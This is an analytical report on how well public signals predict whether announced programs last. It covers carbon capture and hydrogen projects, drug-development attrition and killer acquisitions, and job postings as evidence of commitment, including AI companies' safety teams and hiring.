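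Failure rates differ greatly between types of plant. Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage*, found that companies had built more than 70% of the proposed projects in natural gas processing, where the technology is mature, about 60% of other industrial projects, and around 10% of those at power plants. The 88% failure rate is therefore far too high for a gas-processing project. Kazlou and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the projects companies are planning now, which include fewer power plants than before, and lowered the expected failure rate from 88% to 76%.

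Abdulla and colleagues then asked which features distinguished the successful projects. They identified 51 carbon capture projects in the United States and found enough documentation to study 39. Two people independently scored each project on 12 features, such as its cost, its location and the strength of public opposition, and compared their scores. The researchers analysed the scores with a linear regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns. Separately, they asked 14 experts, most of them from industry, to judge how much each feature mattered.

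| Feature | Linear regression | Random forest | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | Important | Important | Important |
| Maturity of the technology | Important | Important | Important |
| Credibility of revenues | Important | Important | Important |
| Credibility of government incentives | Important | Not significant | Ranked 1st of 12 |
| Legal and regulatory problems | Ranked 4th | Ranked 4th | Ranked 7th |
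| Burden of disposing of the carbon dioxide | Not significant | Not significant | Ranked 4th |
| Jobs promised | Not significant | Important | Ranked last |

Developers abandoned 13 of the 14 most expensive projects. The other was the Kemper plant, where the electricity company Southern Company had planned to use a gasification system that nobody had built before. Southern Company finished the plant but dropped the carbon capture and ran it on natural gas. An observer who checked only whether the plant existed would have counted it as a success, even though the work that made it notable had ended.

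Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) also found that larger projects were more likely to fail. In their study of 263 carbon capture projects between 1995 and 2018, each additional million tonnes of planned annual capacity meant a nearly 50% higher risk that developers would stop a project or put it on hold. If that effect compounds, a project with 3 million tonnes more annual capacity has more than three times the risk.

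The strongest evidence that a project would have revenue was a contract with a buyer. Of the 15 successful industrial projects, 11 had arranged to sell their carbon dioxide to oil producers, who inject it underground to push out more oil. But the IEA found that only about 20% of the hydrogen volume in purchase agreements signed in 2025 had firm contractual backing, so a customer named in an announcement may not be firmly committed to buying.

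Failure was associated with two features that make a project sound impressive: reliance on government incentives and promises of many jobs. In the linear regression, failed projects relied more on incentives than successful ones did, but the result for jobs was not statistically significant. Abdulla and colleagues explain that the projects with the largest promises were usually expensive, risky and prominent, and depended on politicians who could withdraw their support. The promised jobs probably did not cause the failures, but readers can still treat large job promises as a warning sign.

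These findings are a limited guide to new projects. Thirty-nine projects is a small sample for testing 12 features, especially when some of them, such as high cost, new technology and subsidies, often occur together. Companies had built 20 of the 39 projects, a much higher share than in the industry as a whole, so the sample may lack many proposals that developers abandoned early and that left little documentation. Even if developers had built none of the 12 projects left out for lack of documentation, the US success rate would still be 39%. Some features, such as lawsuits and permit refusals, may also appear only after the announcement. Cost and the maturity of the technology are more useful for prediction because a reader can usually estimate both on the day of the announcement.

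### What a pilot tests

A pilot, or demonstration, runs a technology on a limited scale to find out whether it works in normal use, what it costs and what goes wrong. It can succeed even if it closes, because its main product is information. Pilots also often have different sponsors from commercial plants, and those sponsors may have no plan or budget for the next stage.

The US Department of Energy contributed $190 million to Petra Nova, a carbon capture demonstration at a coal-fired power plant in Texas, and the Japanese government also supported it. Its owners had mothballed it by August 2020, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, judged it successful in *Failing Toward Success* (2020). ITIF reasoned that the capture equipment had caused many outages but fewer each year, and that a second plant using the same lessons should cost about 30% less.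 This is a reasonable way to judge a public investment in learning, but describing the program as continuing would be misleading.

A good pilot may not lead to another plant. Even with the 30% saving, someone still has to pay the other 70%, and the government had helped to fund the first plant because private companies would not take the whole risk. Abdulla and colleagues place carbon capture in what investors call the "valley of death", the stage between a few subsidized demonstrations and the point at which companies can build plants profitably without help. A pilot's technical results cannot show whether anyone will fund that stage.

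Some costs become clear only when a company tries to build at full size. Factories can mass-produce the core of a hydrogen plant's electrolyser, but engineers have to adapt much of the surrounding equipment to each site. Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that complex, customized technologies tend to have high failure rates, unlike solar panels and wind turbines, which are standard units that companies install in large numbers. A small test is better evidence that a project can expand when expansion means adding more of the same unit than when it means designing something much larger.

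A company can also change its strategy while the technology still works. In January 2026, Honda and General Motors decided to end production of hydrogen fuel cells at their US joint venture. According to the IEA, Honda announced at the same time that it planned to start mass-producing a new generation of fuel cells for heavy vehicles in 2027. A headline about either decision alone would have given the wrong impression of Honda's commitment to hydrogen.

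### Hydrogen vehicles: pilots that ended and pilots that grew

Several European cities have given up their hydrogen buses. Aberdeen decided to sell its fleet and switch to electric buses because of concerns about its refuelling station's reliability, and Liverpool abandoned its program for similar reasons. Dijon dropped hydrogen buses after its hydrogen suppliers failed. The IEA does not state how many cities had started such pilots, so these cases do not show what share of such pilots were abandoned. The number of hydrogen buses in use in Europe still rose to about 850 in 2025. Germany, where government funding had supported them for years, accounted for more than two-thirds of new registrations.

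China's pilots grew much larger. The government chose groups of cities, which could receive vehicle subsidies only if they met targets for vehicle numbers, refuelling and hydrogen prices. By the end of 2025, the world had more than 35,000 hydrogen trucks, over five times as many as three years earlier, and more than 95% of them were in China. In March 2026, the government announced a further program worth up to 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion), with a target of 100,000 hydrogen vehicles by 2030.

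Funding for the Chinese pilots was tied to the fuel supply as well as the vehicles, and the government kept paying for further rounds. In Aberdeen and Dijon, the fuel supply was the weak point. Cost probably doesn't explain the difference, since battery-powered trucks were cheaper to run than hydrogen trucks in China too, and outnumbered them by more than 25 to 1. Before a pilot starts, an outsider can ask who will supply the fuel, what happens if that supplier fails, and whether anyone has set aside money for a second stage.

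Growth that depends on subsidies can stop when the subsidies end, or never start where they are weak. China's policy has concentrated on heavy vehicles. In 2025 the number of hydrogen trucks was still rising, but Chinese buyers bought only five hydrogen cars. Even so, the carmaker Changan announced a new hydrogen SUV in early 2026.

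## Which drug programs are dropped, and could outsiders have seen it coming?

In energy, the final investment decision is the clearest public checkpoint between an announcement and a finished plant. Drug development has several checkpoints, and companies must report many of them to regulators or public registries. Researchers can therefore follow thousands of drugs from the laboratory to approval or abandonment, even when the drugs change owners.

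### The stages of a drug program

In the preclinical stage, a company tests a possible drug in the laboratory and in animals. It then needs permission from a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to test the drug in people. In phase 1, researchers give it to a small group of healthy volunteers or patients to study its safety and find suitable doses. In phase 2, they test whether the drug works in a larger group of patients. In phase 3, they try to confirm the result in a much larger group and compare the drug with standard treatments. The company can then apply for approval to sell the drug, and the regulator reviews all the evidence before deciding.

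Conter and Ion calculated in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* that the three trial phases take about six years on average, and about ten for cancer drugs. Before each trial starts, its sponsor (the organization that finances and runs it) chooses endpoints, the results that will decide whether the trial succeeded. Sponsors have had to report information on their US trials since 2007. According to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), if they stop a trial listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, they must give a reason in their own words.

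Sponsors enter these records themselves, and many of the entries are incomplete. In *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials*, researchers counted 57 of 139 trials as discontinued. The registry listed only 28 of the 57 as terminated or withdrawn. It listed the other 29 as "unknown", so some of them may have ended without the sponsor reporting it. Sponsors had given a reason for only 24 of the 57. The researchers emailed investigators on 24 of the other 33 and learned the reason for two. Reasons were missing less often in a larger sample from Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication, which found that sponsors gave no specific reason for 24.1% of the trials terminated between 2010 and 2021.

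### How many drugs reach approval?

*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,092 drugs that 18 large companies tested in people between 2006 and 2022. The FDA approved 274 new drugs from these companies in the same period. The average success rate was 14.3%, and company rates ranged from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen.

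The 14.3% average gives each company equal weight. Dividing all the approvals by all the drugs gives 13.1%. The figure for Amgen appears to be wrong, because the paper lists 13 approvals from the company's 95 drugs, which is 13.7%. Correcting it lowers the average to 13.8% and makes Novo Nordisk's rate the highest, at 21%. Novo Nordisk had only 29 drugs, so one more or one fewer approval would have changed its rate by more than three percentage points.

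Earlier estimates ranged from under 7% to over 25%, and researchers usually cite 10%. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted a drug as successful once the FDA had approved it for any disease, even if attempts to extend it to a second disease failed. They suggest that this is why their rate is higher than most recent ones. They also chose companies that had existed throughout the period and had been consistently successful in research, so their rate may overstate a small start-up's chances. On the other hand, some of the drugs were still in trials in 2022 and may win approval later.

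A drug's chance of approval depends heavily on how far it has got in development. Conter and Ion tracked each combination of a drug and a disease, leaving out those still in development, and counted approvals in the United States, the European Union or Japan. The table gives the chance of eventual approval, calculated from their figures.

| Stage the drug has entered | All drugs | Cancer drugs | Anti-infective drugs |
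|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| Phase 1 | 21% | 8% | 32% |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Phase 3 | 63% | 45% | 74% |

A reader who knows only the stage and the disease can therefore tell a program with a 4% chance from one with a 74% chance. Phase 2 is the hardest stage of human trials, and fewer than half of drugs get past it. The start of a phase 3 trial is a good sign partly because the drug has passed phase 2 and partly because the company has decided to pay for a much larger trial.

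Investors seem to take these odds into account. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2026) used stock market reactions to companies' announcements to estimate what their drugs were worth. The average drug developed by a small firm was worth $2.16 billion, but the average at the preclinical stage was $50 million, after allowing for the risk of failure, the remaining costs and the years of waiting.

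McKinsey's *How biopharmaceutical leaders optimize their portfolio strategies* reports that the top companies dropped an average of 22% of their programs a year in 2018–2019 and 21% a year in 2023–2024. At a constant 21% a year, companies would drop more than two-thirds of their programs within five years. Individual companies dropped between 11% and 37% in a single year, and some of those whose rates changed sharply had just made a big acquisition or cut costs.

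### Scientific failures and business decisions

A company may drop a drug because it is unsafe or doesn't work. It may also drop a promising drug because a competitor is ahead, the market looks too small, or the company needs the money elsewhere. Knowing how common each reason is would help outsiders predict cancellations, but the estimates differ widely.

*Competition and Attrition in Drug Development* (Khmelnitskaya, 2021) models companies that consider their competitors' research when deciding whether to continue developing a drug. It uses the histories of experimental drugs, their trial results and data on each disease to separate clinical failures from strategic withdrawals, in which competition makes continuing unprofitable. Strategic withdrawals accounted for 8.4% of all dropped drugs, and for as much as 35% in some diseases.

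In the model, new drugs would reach patients at a 23% higher rate without strategic withdrawals. The effect is large because approvals are rare. If 10 of every 100 drugs reach the market, strategic withdrawals account for 8.4% of the other 90, or about eight drugs. Only two or three of those would have to succeed to raise approvals by 23%.

When researchers instead count the reasons that sponsors give for stopping trials, business decisions usually have a much larger share.

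| Sample of stopped trials | Business or strategic decision | Lack of efficacy | Lack of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 drug trials in China | 26.9% | 22.4% | 2.2% |
| 298 trials in China, 2013–2019 | 16.7% | 13.1% | 2.5% |
| US trials in a commercial database | about 27% | 12% | 6% |

The first row comes from *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials*, the second from *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China*, and the third from Conter and Ion. The reasons are even more unevenly split in *Discontinued and Suspended clinical trials in 2024*, from Springer Nature's drug database AdisInsight. Between January and July 2024, 226 trials stopped because of sponsors' strategic decisions and 65 because they failed to show efficacy or safety.

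Much of the gap between these figures and the 8.4% arises because the researchers counted different things. Khmelnitskaya studied drugs, but the registries list trials, and a company can stop a trial and keep developing the drug. Of the 312 Chinese trials, 90 later restarted. In the database Conter and Ion used, the label "drug strategy shift" means the company is still developing the drug for another disease or has moved to a follow-on drug. More than a third of the trials the database lists as terminated never started.

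Counting only stopped trials also leaves out many scientific failures, because a trial can run to its planned end and show that the drug doesn't work. In Conter and Ion's data for all countries, sponsors cited business decisions for about 8,400 terminated trials and efficacy or safety for at most 4,400. Another 6,800 trials finished with negative results, which brings the scientific failures to about 11,200, more than the business decisions. The true number is probably higher, since the results of 24,000 completed trials were unknown.

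The registry studies also use "strategic" more broadly than the model, where it refers to competition. CancerNetwork's *Elucidating conditions for trial termination in head and neck studies* uses it for any non-scientific decision by the sponsor to end a trial early, which could include a merger, a budget cut or a change of leadership. Sponsors word their own reasons for stopping a trial, so a company may describe a drug with mediocre results as a low commercial priority. That description can be accurate, since a drug that works slightly worse than its competitors may be impossible to sell at a profit.

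The reasons trials stop also depend on who funds them. In *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials*, industry-funded trials ended early about equally often for scientific (20 trials), business (19) and practical (18) reasons. Among trials with other funders, 39 ended early for practical reasons and nine for scientific ones. A registry with many university and hospital trials will therefore contain many that could not find enough patients. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, researchers used a language model to sort 28,561 stopped trials by reason. Poor enrollment was the most common, at 37%, compared with 8% for negative results and 3% for safety or side effects. In *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, 68% of the 905 terminated trials with posted results had ended for reasons other than the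 data they produced.

Neither set of figures gives the share of all drugs that companies drop for business reasons. The 8.4% is more useful for judging the effect of competition, although it depends on a model's assumptions. The registry figures better show why a particular trial might stop, and they suggest that an outsider who follows only the science will fail to predict many of the trials that end.

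### Are business terminations becoming more common?

In January 2026, Epistemic AI (2026), which sells AI software for drug research, announced that the termination rate for phase 2 and 3 trials had doubled from 11% to 22% in a decade. The press release is based on *Analysis of phase II and phase III clinical trial terminations from 2013 to 2023*, which Heather Bowling, a vice president at the company, published with three coauthors in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2025. They used the company's AI tools to examine 3,180 terminated trials. According to the release, terminations for safety and operational reasons stayed fairly stable, while mergers, changes of priorities and other business reasons drove the increase and overtook lack of efficacy as the leading cause.

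McKinsey found no such increase in the share of programs that leading companies dropped. It suggests that people may be talking about growing cuts because there are more programs, so a steady rate of about 21% produces more cancellations. Both findings can be correct because Epistemic AI counted later-stage trials, while McKinsey counted whole programs at the largest companies, and about half of the drugs those companies dropped were in phase 1. Conter and Ion also found that sponsors had become more likely to cite business reasons, mostly after 2020. There is therefore fairly good evidence that business-related trial terminations have risen, but it doesn't show that drug programs have become less likely to survive.

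### Killer acquisitions

Sometimes a program ends because its owner changes. Questcor, a US drug company, had a monopoly with Acthar, a treatment for infantile spasms and other serious conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and then did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, argued that Questcor bought the rights to protect its monopoly. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tried to find out how common such cases are.

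Their model shows why a company might buy a drug that it doesn't want to develop. Suppose an established company earns $100 million from its drug. A start-up could spend $40 million to develop a rival drug that would earn it $60 million, leaving it $20 million after costs. The competition would cut the established company's earnings to $55 million. If the established company bought the new drug and developed it, it would spend the same $40 million but raise its total earnings by only $25 million, to $125 million, because the new drug would take sales from the old one. If it kept the new drug off the market instead, it would avoid losing $45 million. It could therefore pay the start-up $30 million, close the project, and be $15 million better off than if it had faced the competition. The motive is weaker if several similar drugs are already on sale, because the established company has less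 to protect.

To test this, Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies had started between 1989 and 2010. They used Pharmaprojects, a commercial database that records patent applications, trial registrations and other steps, and continues to follow a drug when its owner changes. About 22% of the projects belonged to companies that others later acquired. The researchers classed about 23% of these acquired projects as overlapping, meaning that the new owner already had a drug or project for the same condition that worked in the same way. For example, two drugs that lower blood pressure by blocking calcium channels would overlap.

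Companies had reported ending only 14% of the projects, although earlier research suggests that they drop more than 80%. The researchers therefore checked whether the database recorded any development activity each year, and treated a lasting lack of activity as a sign that the project had ended. This method is reasonable for drug development because the steps are standardized and expensive, so a company is unlikely to complete one just for show.

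After an acquisition, overlapping projects had a 13.4% chance of recorded activity each year, compared with 17.5% for projects without overlap. The difference is 4.1 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 23.4%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 2% to 45% based on its standard error. The two groups had developed at similar rates before the acquisitions. Afterwards, overlapping projects were also 14.9 percentage points more likely to have no further activity.

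Two other results fit the model. In markets with few existing drugs, overlapping projects were 36% less likely to show activity in a given year than other acquired projects, while in more competitive markets the researchers found no significant difference. The drop in activity was also concentrated where the buyer's patent had more than five years left, although this result relied on a smaller sample and varied with the statistical method.

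Deal sizes are the most direct evidence of intent. US companies must notify the authorities of acquisitions above a certain value. Only purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below that threshold. Of the drugs in deals up to 5% below it, 94.6% were later discontinued and 1.8% went on sale. For deals up to 5% above it, the figures were 83.3% and 9.1%. Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison around an arbitrary lower value and found no significant difference, so the small gap in price probably does not explain the result.

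They also tested several innocent explanations:

| Possible explanation | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer kept only the best of several projects | Companies with a single project | The fall was larger |
| The buyer was slow | Projects with some activity after the acquisition | Overlapping projects were developed at a similar rate |
| The buyer wanted the technology | Chemical similarity of the buyer's later drugs, and its patent citations | No sign that it reused the technology |
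| The buyer wanted the scientists | Where inventors went and how many patents they filed | Only 22% joined the buyer, and they then filed 30% fewer patents |
| The project was already failing | Earlier activity and the price paid | No sign of earlier decline or a lower price |

The researchers then estimated how many acquisitions were "killer" ones. They assumed that buyers immediately closed some of the overlapping projects, with no chance of further activity, and that the rest continued at the normal 17.5% rate. To bring the group's average down to 13.4%, buyers would have to close 23.4% of it. Overlapping projects made up 22.7% of all acquired projects, so the closures came to 5.3% of acquisitions, or about 46 a year. Replacing the 17.5% with 19.9%, the rate for projects that nobody acquired, gives 7.4%, or 63 a year.

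Cunningham and colleagues call these figures conservative, but another calculation in the paper, based on projects with no further activity, gives a minimum of 29 a year. None of the figures is a count of identified cases. A company that owns two similar drugs may have good reasons to continue only one, even if it bought the second in good faith. The company's motive hardly matters for predicting whether a program will continue, because overlap is a bad sign either way, though it matters much more to authorities deciding whether to block a deal.

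### When the money runs out

Large drug companies can pay for research from the sales of existing drugs, while small ones usually have to sell shares. If investors lose interest, a small company may have to stop a trial that is going well. Conter and Ion's study of this risk provides some of the closest available evidence on how a budget shock affects research programs.

Sponsors cited lack of funding for 2.2% of terminated US trials in 2000 and 7.8% in 2023. Other changes had also left programs more dependent on outside money. The 20 largest companies sponsored 28% of trials worldwide in 2003 but 11% in 2023. Projects that finished in 2023 took 40% longer than those that finished in 2001. Researchers were also testing more drugs aimed at biological targets that had no approved drug.

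Conter and Ion compared the terminations with three measures of stock market conditions: an index of investor sentiment, the volume of initial public offerings (in which companies first sell shares to the public), and the VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to fluctuate. They did not measure each company's cost of raising money. Sponsors cited lack of funding more often when sentiment was low, offerings were scarce or expected volatility was high. The 20 largest companies cited it less often, and sponsors of long trials cited it more often.

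These conditions predict the yearly share of terminations due to funding much better than they predict individual cases. Together with a steady upward trend, they account for 83% of the variation in that share, though the trend alone accounts for 55%. Some of the fit may be luck, because there are only 24 years of data. Across 25,070 individual terminations, the trend, the size of the sponsor, the length of the trial and market conditions together explain only 0.3% of the variation. In a bad year for raising money, an outsider could have expected more underfunded trials to stop, but could not have identified them from this information.

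The sample also contains only trials that ended early, so it cannot show how much a bad market raises the chance that a running trial will stop. A small company's published accounts might help outsiders judge that risk, since they show how much cash the company has and how quickly it is spending it.

A drug with a rich owner can still be dropped, but the likely reasons differ. The largest companies were less likely to cite a lack of funding and more likely to cite a business decision. A small company with one drug has a strong reason to continue for as long as it can pay. A large company compares each drug with dozens of others, and may drop one that a small company would have kept.

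### After a partner leaves

Small companies often license a drug to a larger partner, which pays for some of the development. The program can continue after the partner announces its withdrawal. *Deal Terminations Not The End Of The Road For Licensed Drugs*, an article in the trade magazine *In Vivo*, reviewed nine years of terminated deals. About half of the drugs remained in development after the partner left, and nearly two-thirds of those advanced by at least one phase. About 14% of all the drugs from the terminated deals eventually won approval.

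This is close to the average for the 18 large companies, but losing a partner may still have hurt the drugs' chances. Licensed drugs may have been further along or more promising than the average drug entering phase 1, and so more likely to succeed if the partner had stayed. Some of the approvals were also in countries that the terminated deal had not covered. Still, the figures show that one company's exit should not count as a cancellation until the remaining owner's plans are clear. Outsiders can check whether that owner has registered a new trial, found another partner or raised more money.

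### What an outsider could have seen

When a company announces a drug program, a reader can usually find out its stage, the disease it targets, who owns it and whether the owner sells a similar drug. The stage and the disease are the most useful. If a drug has an 8% chance of approval, ordinary signs of the company's commitment won't make success likely, because the main risk is that the drug doesn't work.

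After an acquisition, overlap helps predict whether a project will continue. The estimates in *Killer Acquisitions* imply that about 29% of acquired projects without overlap, and 14% of those with it, had any recorded activity afterwards. Given how common overlap was, its likelihood ratio is about 0.5, so learning that a project overlaps roughly halves its odds of continuing. The effect should be stronger when the buyer has few competitors and a long-lasting patent, both of which are public information. But most projects without overlap also had no recorded activity afterwards, so an acquired project is unlikely to continue in either case.

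A large acquisition or a cost-cutting program at the parent company is another reason to recheck its projects. Endings are hardest to foresee when they depend on private information, such as an early look at disappointing data or a meeting where managers ranked the drug below another. An outsider may then have to wait for a missed milestone. Since phase 3 usually follows phase 2, the company has probably stopped developing a drug if several years pass after a finished phase 2 trial without a phase 3 trial.

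Safety research at AI companies has few comparable milestones, probably because of how the two industries earn money. A drug company cannot sell a drug until a regulator approves it, so it has to complete steps outsiders can observe. An AI company can usually continue, redirect or end a safety project without outside approval, and the project may never lead to a product. Progress is also harder to define. The sponsor of a phase 3 trial chooses the endpoints before the trial begins, while a goal as broad as Superalignment's has no agreed equivalent of passing phase 2. If such a team publishes nothing for a year, it may have lost its staff or computing power, or it may be working on something difficult or confidential. An AI company could let outsiders tell the difference by committing in advance to produce results by set dates and to allow outside checks.

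## Does hiring show that a program will last?

AI companies publish few milestones for their safety research, but they advertise jobs. Hiring should be better evidence of commitment than a statement, because a company has to keep paying the people it hires. But a company can advertise a job without filling it, or move the people it hires to other work. OpenAI invited applications when it announced its Superalignment team, then disbanded the team less than a year later.

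### What hiring commits a company to

Advertising a job costs almost nothing. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) warn in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. Some employers also keep advertising when they are not hiring. In *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren’t Real*, Bernard describes a laid-off copywriter who answered an advertising agency's listing. The agency first told him to check back in two weeks, and later told him to try again in the summer.

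A filled job is better evidence that a program will last than a job listing is. OpenAI listed one safety job at $555,000 and had filled it by February 2026, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026). The new employee came from Anthropic, a competitor, so the hire added someone to OpenAI's safety staff without necessarily adding anyone to the field.

Even high salaries may be too small to deter a large company from bluffing. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering $245,000 to $285,000 for a policy manager specializing in chemical weapons and explosives. Ten people at the top of that range would cost $2.85 million a year, not counting shares and benefits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reported that Anthropic's personnel expenses were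 $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. Ten salaries would be a serious commitment for a start-up, but they are about 0.05% of Anthropic's yearly spending on staff.

A company can also reverse a hire more cheaply than a non-cancellable order for parts. A machine-learning engineer hired for a safety team would keep most of their value to the company if moved to a product team. An AI company has few other uses for a chemical weapons specialist, so by this reasoning hiring one is a stronger sign that a program will last than hiring another engineer, although the company can still dismiss either of them.

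### What job postings predict about companies

In *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, Gutiérrez, Lourie and colleagues (2020) tested whether changes in the number of jobs a company advertises predict how well it will do. Their data came from the websites of more than 14,000 public and private companies, according to IR Magazine's *Do investors look at job postings?* When a company advertised more jobs, its staff, overheads, sales and earnings tended to grow over the following year, according to the results quoted in LinkUp's *The Market Reaction to Job Listing Data*.

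A company may advertise 50 jobs because it is expanding or because 50 people have left. Gutiérrez and colleagues found that job postings predicted company performance better when they were probably for growth rather than replacement. Share prices also rose when postings increased, and rose more when the company was probably hiring for growth.

Job postings may be informative partly because companies write them for applicants, not investors. Alexander Nekrasov, who co-wrote the study, told The Wall Street Journal that companies do not have to disclose their hiring beyond the number of employees at the end of the year (*Savvy Investors Look to Job Postings to Predict a Company's Performance*, 2020). Postings could become less informative if companies know that outsiders are watching them. Journalists already write about AI safety vacancies, so an AI company can get some publicity from advertising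 a job even if it hires nobody.

The relationship also seems to hold over longer periods. *Identifying Overvalued Stocks with Corporate Job Postings* found that the rate of postings predicted growth in sales and gross profit for at least three years, after allowing for factors such as research spending.

The kind of job a company advertises matters too. In *Firm Technology Upgrading Through Emerging Work*, Atalay and Sarada (2020) studied job advertisements printed in three US newspapers between 1940 and 2000. They dated each job title by the years it appeared, then measured whether a company was advertising for new or outdated kinds of work. For example, a company seeking an operator for a comptometer, a mechanical calculator, might have been ahead of its time in 1940 but not in the 1970s.

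Among publicly traded companies, those whose job titles were one standard deviation newer had 4% faster sales growth over the next five years and 6% faster growth over the next ten. Among all companies, those advertising emerging work were more likely to survive, and those advertising disappearing work were more likely to close.

An observer at the time could not have used this measure, because it depends on when each title later became common or died out. Atalay and Sarada left out titles that appeared in fewer than 20 advertisements, which is sensible for dating a title but removes many kinds of work that companies tried briefly and abandoned. They could identify the employer in only 252,000 of the remaining 5.21 million advertisements, about 5%.

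All of these studies are about companies, and a growing company can still close programs. OpenAI disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team in February 2026. A month later, its plan to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year became public, according to Intelligibberish's unsigned article *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). Growth could even end a small program sooner if it gives the company more profitable work for the same people. To find out whether hiring predicts survival, researchers would need to follow many new teams and check whether those that filled their vacancies lasted longer than those that did not.

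### Diversity roles after 2020

The closest available test comes from corporate diversity teams. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, many US companies made public commitments to diversity, equity and inclusion and hired people to carry them out. Revelio Labs, which analyzes workforce data, later found that at more than 600 companies that had laid off workers, attrition was 33% in diversity roles and 21% in other roles.

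General layoffs probably do not explain the whole difference, because the other roles were at the same group of companies. But some of it may be because the diversity staff were newer. Companies had expanded these teams quickly, and recent hires often leave sooner than people who have been in a job for years. Attrition also usually includes people who resign, so the 33% is not the share of staff whose jobs the companies cut.

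The sample contains only companies that had layoffs, so it cannot show how diversity teams fared at companies that were not cutting staff, or whether companies that hired for their pledges kept those pledges longer than companies that did not. It also does not show how many programs ended. A company that loses one of its three diversity employees has 33% attrition, whether it replaces that person within a month or has lost the person who ran the whole program.

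The follow-up, Revelio Labs' *The Rise and Fall of DEI in Corporate America* (2025), counted the people in these roles at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small US companies. Their number had fallen about 15% from its mid-2022 peak. The two samples differ, but a reader who took the 33% attrition as the share of diversity work that had ended would probably have overestimated the decline. The 15% average could also hide large differences between companies, since some closed their teams completely.

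Job postings may have given an early warning. By 2022, demand for diversity staff was falling faster than demand for almost any other type of employee. Many companies made large cuts to their diversity teams later, by 2024, as the political climate became less favorable, and more withdrew their commitments after President Trump's second term began in 2025. A fall in hiring might therefore be a more useful signal than the original surge in 2020, from which no one could have predicted the political change. However, this is only one episode.

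Revelio Labs also traced where people went when they left diversity roles:

| Destination | Share of those leaving |
|---|---|
| A different kind of job at another organization | 55% |
| A different kind of job at the same company | 38% |
| Other outcomes, including diversity jobs elsewhere | about 7% |

Total staff numbers can mislead because the 38% who stayed with their employers still counted as employees, but no longer worked full time on the program they were hired for. Some of the work may have continued in another form, since many former diversity staff moved into areas such as recruitment and employee relations.

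Revelio Labs also found that companies with diversity teams hired a higher share of Asian, Black and Hispanic employees, and took this as evidence that the teams were effective. The companies may have differed before they created the teams, so the comparison does not prove that the teams caused the difference. Even if the teams are effective, a company can cut them when its priorities change.

### What AI labs' job openings show

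Denain and Hutcheson, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, examined the jobs leading AI companies were advertising in early March 2026. The biggest change was in sales and related work.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

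These figures show which jobs the companies were trying to fill, but not who already worked there. A company can have a large research staff and a low share of research openings, especially if few researchers leave. The percentages also represent small numbers of jobs. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development made up 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, including about 50 in research. If only some of those 50 were in safety, a few new listings would noticeably change safety's share.

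Denain and Hutcheson consider job postings most informative when they reveal new projects. For example, OpenAI's 15 openings for a consumer device suggested a portable product with a camera. Postings reveal less about existing teams, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a listing is for an expansion or a replacement. They are therefore better evidence that a company is starting a program than that it will continue one.

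Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *Leading AI companies* (updated November 25, 2026). Researchers could use such an archive to see how long each vacancy stays open and whether safety hiring slows before a team closes. But when a listing disappears, the company may have either filled the job or dropped it.

### Which jobs count as safety jobs?

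Denain and Hutcheson did not give a share for safety jobs, and other counts disagree too much to give a reliable current figure. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an unsigned website, counted 58 "Trust & Safety" openings at OpenAI in May 2026. That was about 9% of the company's openings, judging by the site's other percentages. At many technology companies, trust and safety includes handling fraud and abusive users, so some of these jobs may have little to do with controlling advanced AI.

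By contrast, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* reports that OpenAI's alignment team, which works on making AI systems behave as people intend, was not publicly hiring, and it treats the company's safety vacancies as ordinary security work. By that definition, almost none of OpenAI's openings were in AI safety. The two counts may come from different months, but definitions probably matter more. Even sales jobs, which should be easier to recognize, make up about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI in this analysis, compared with around 30% in Epoch AI's.

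Job titles do not settle which jobs to count as safety work. refresh.cv's *Anthropic open jobs* lists "Product Manager, Safeguards Rare Harms" as a product job, although its title suggests harm prevention. The chemical weapons job at Anthropic has "policy manager" in its title. In *Help wanted* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company hires experts in sensitive fields to test its systems and strengthen their defenses before release. These jobs would belong in a count of work on all severe risks, but not in a count of alignment research alone.

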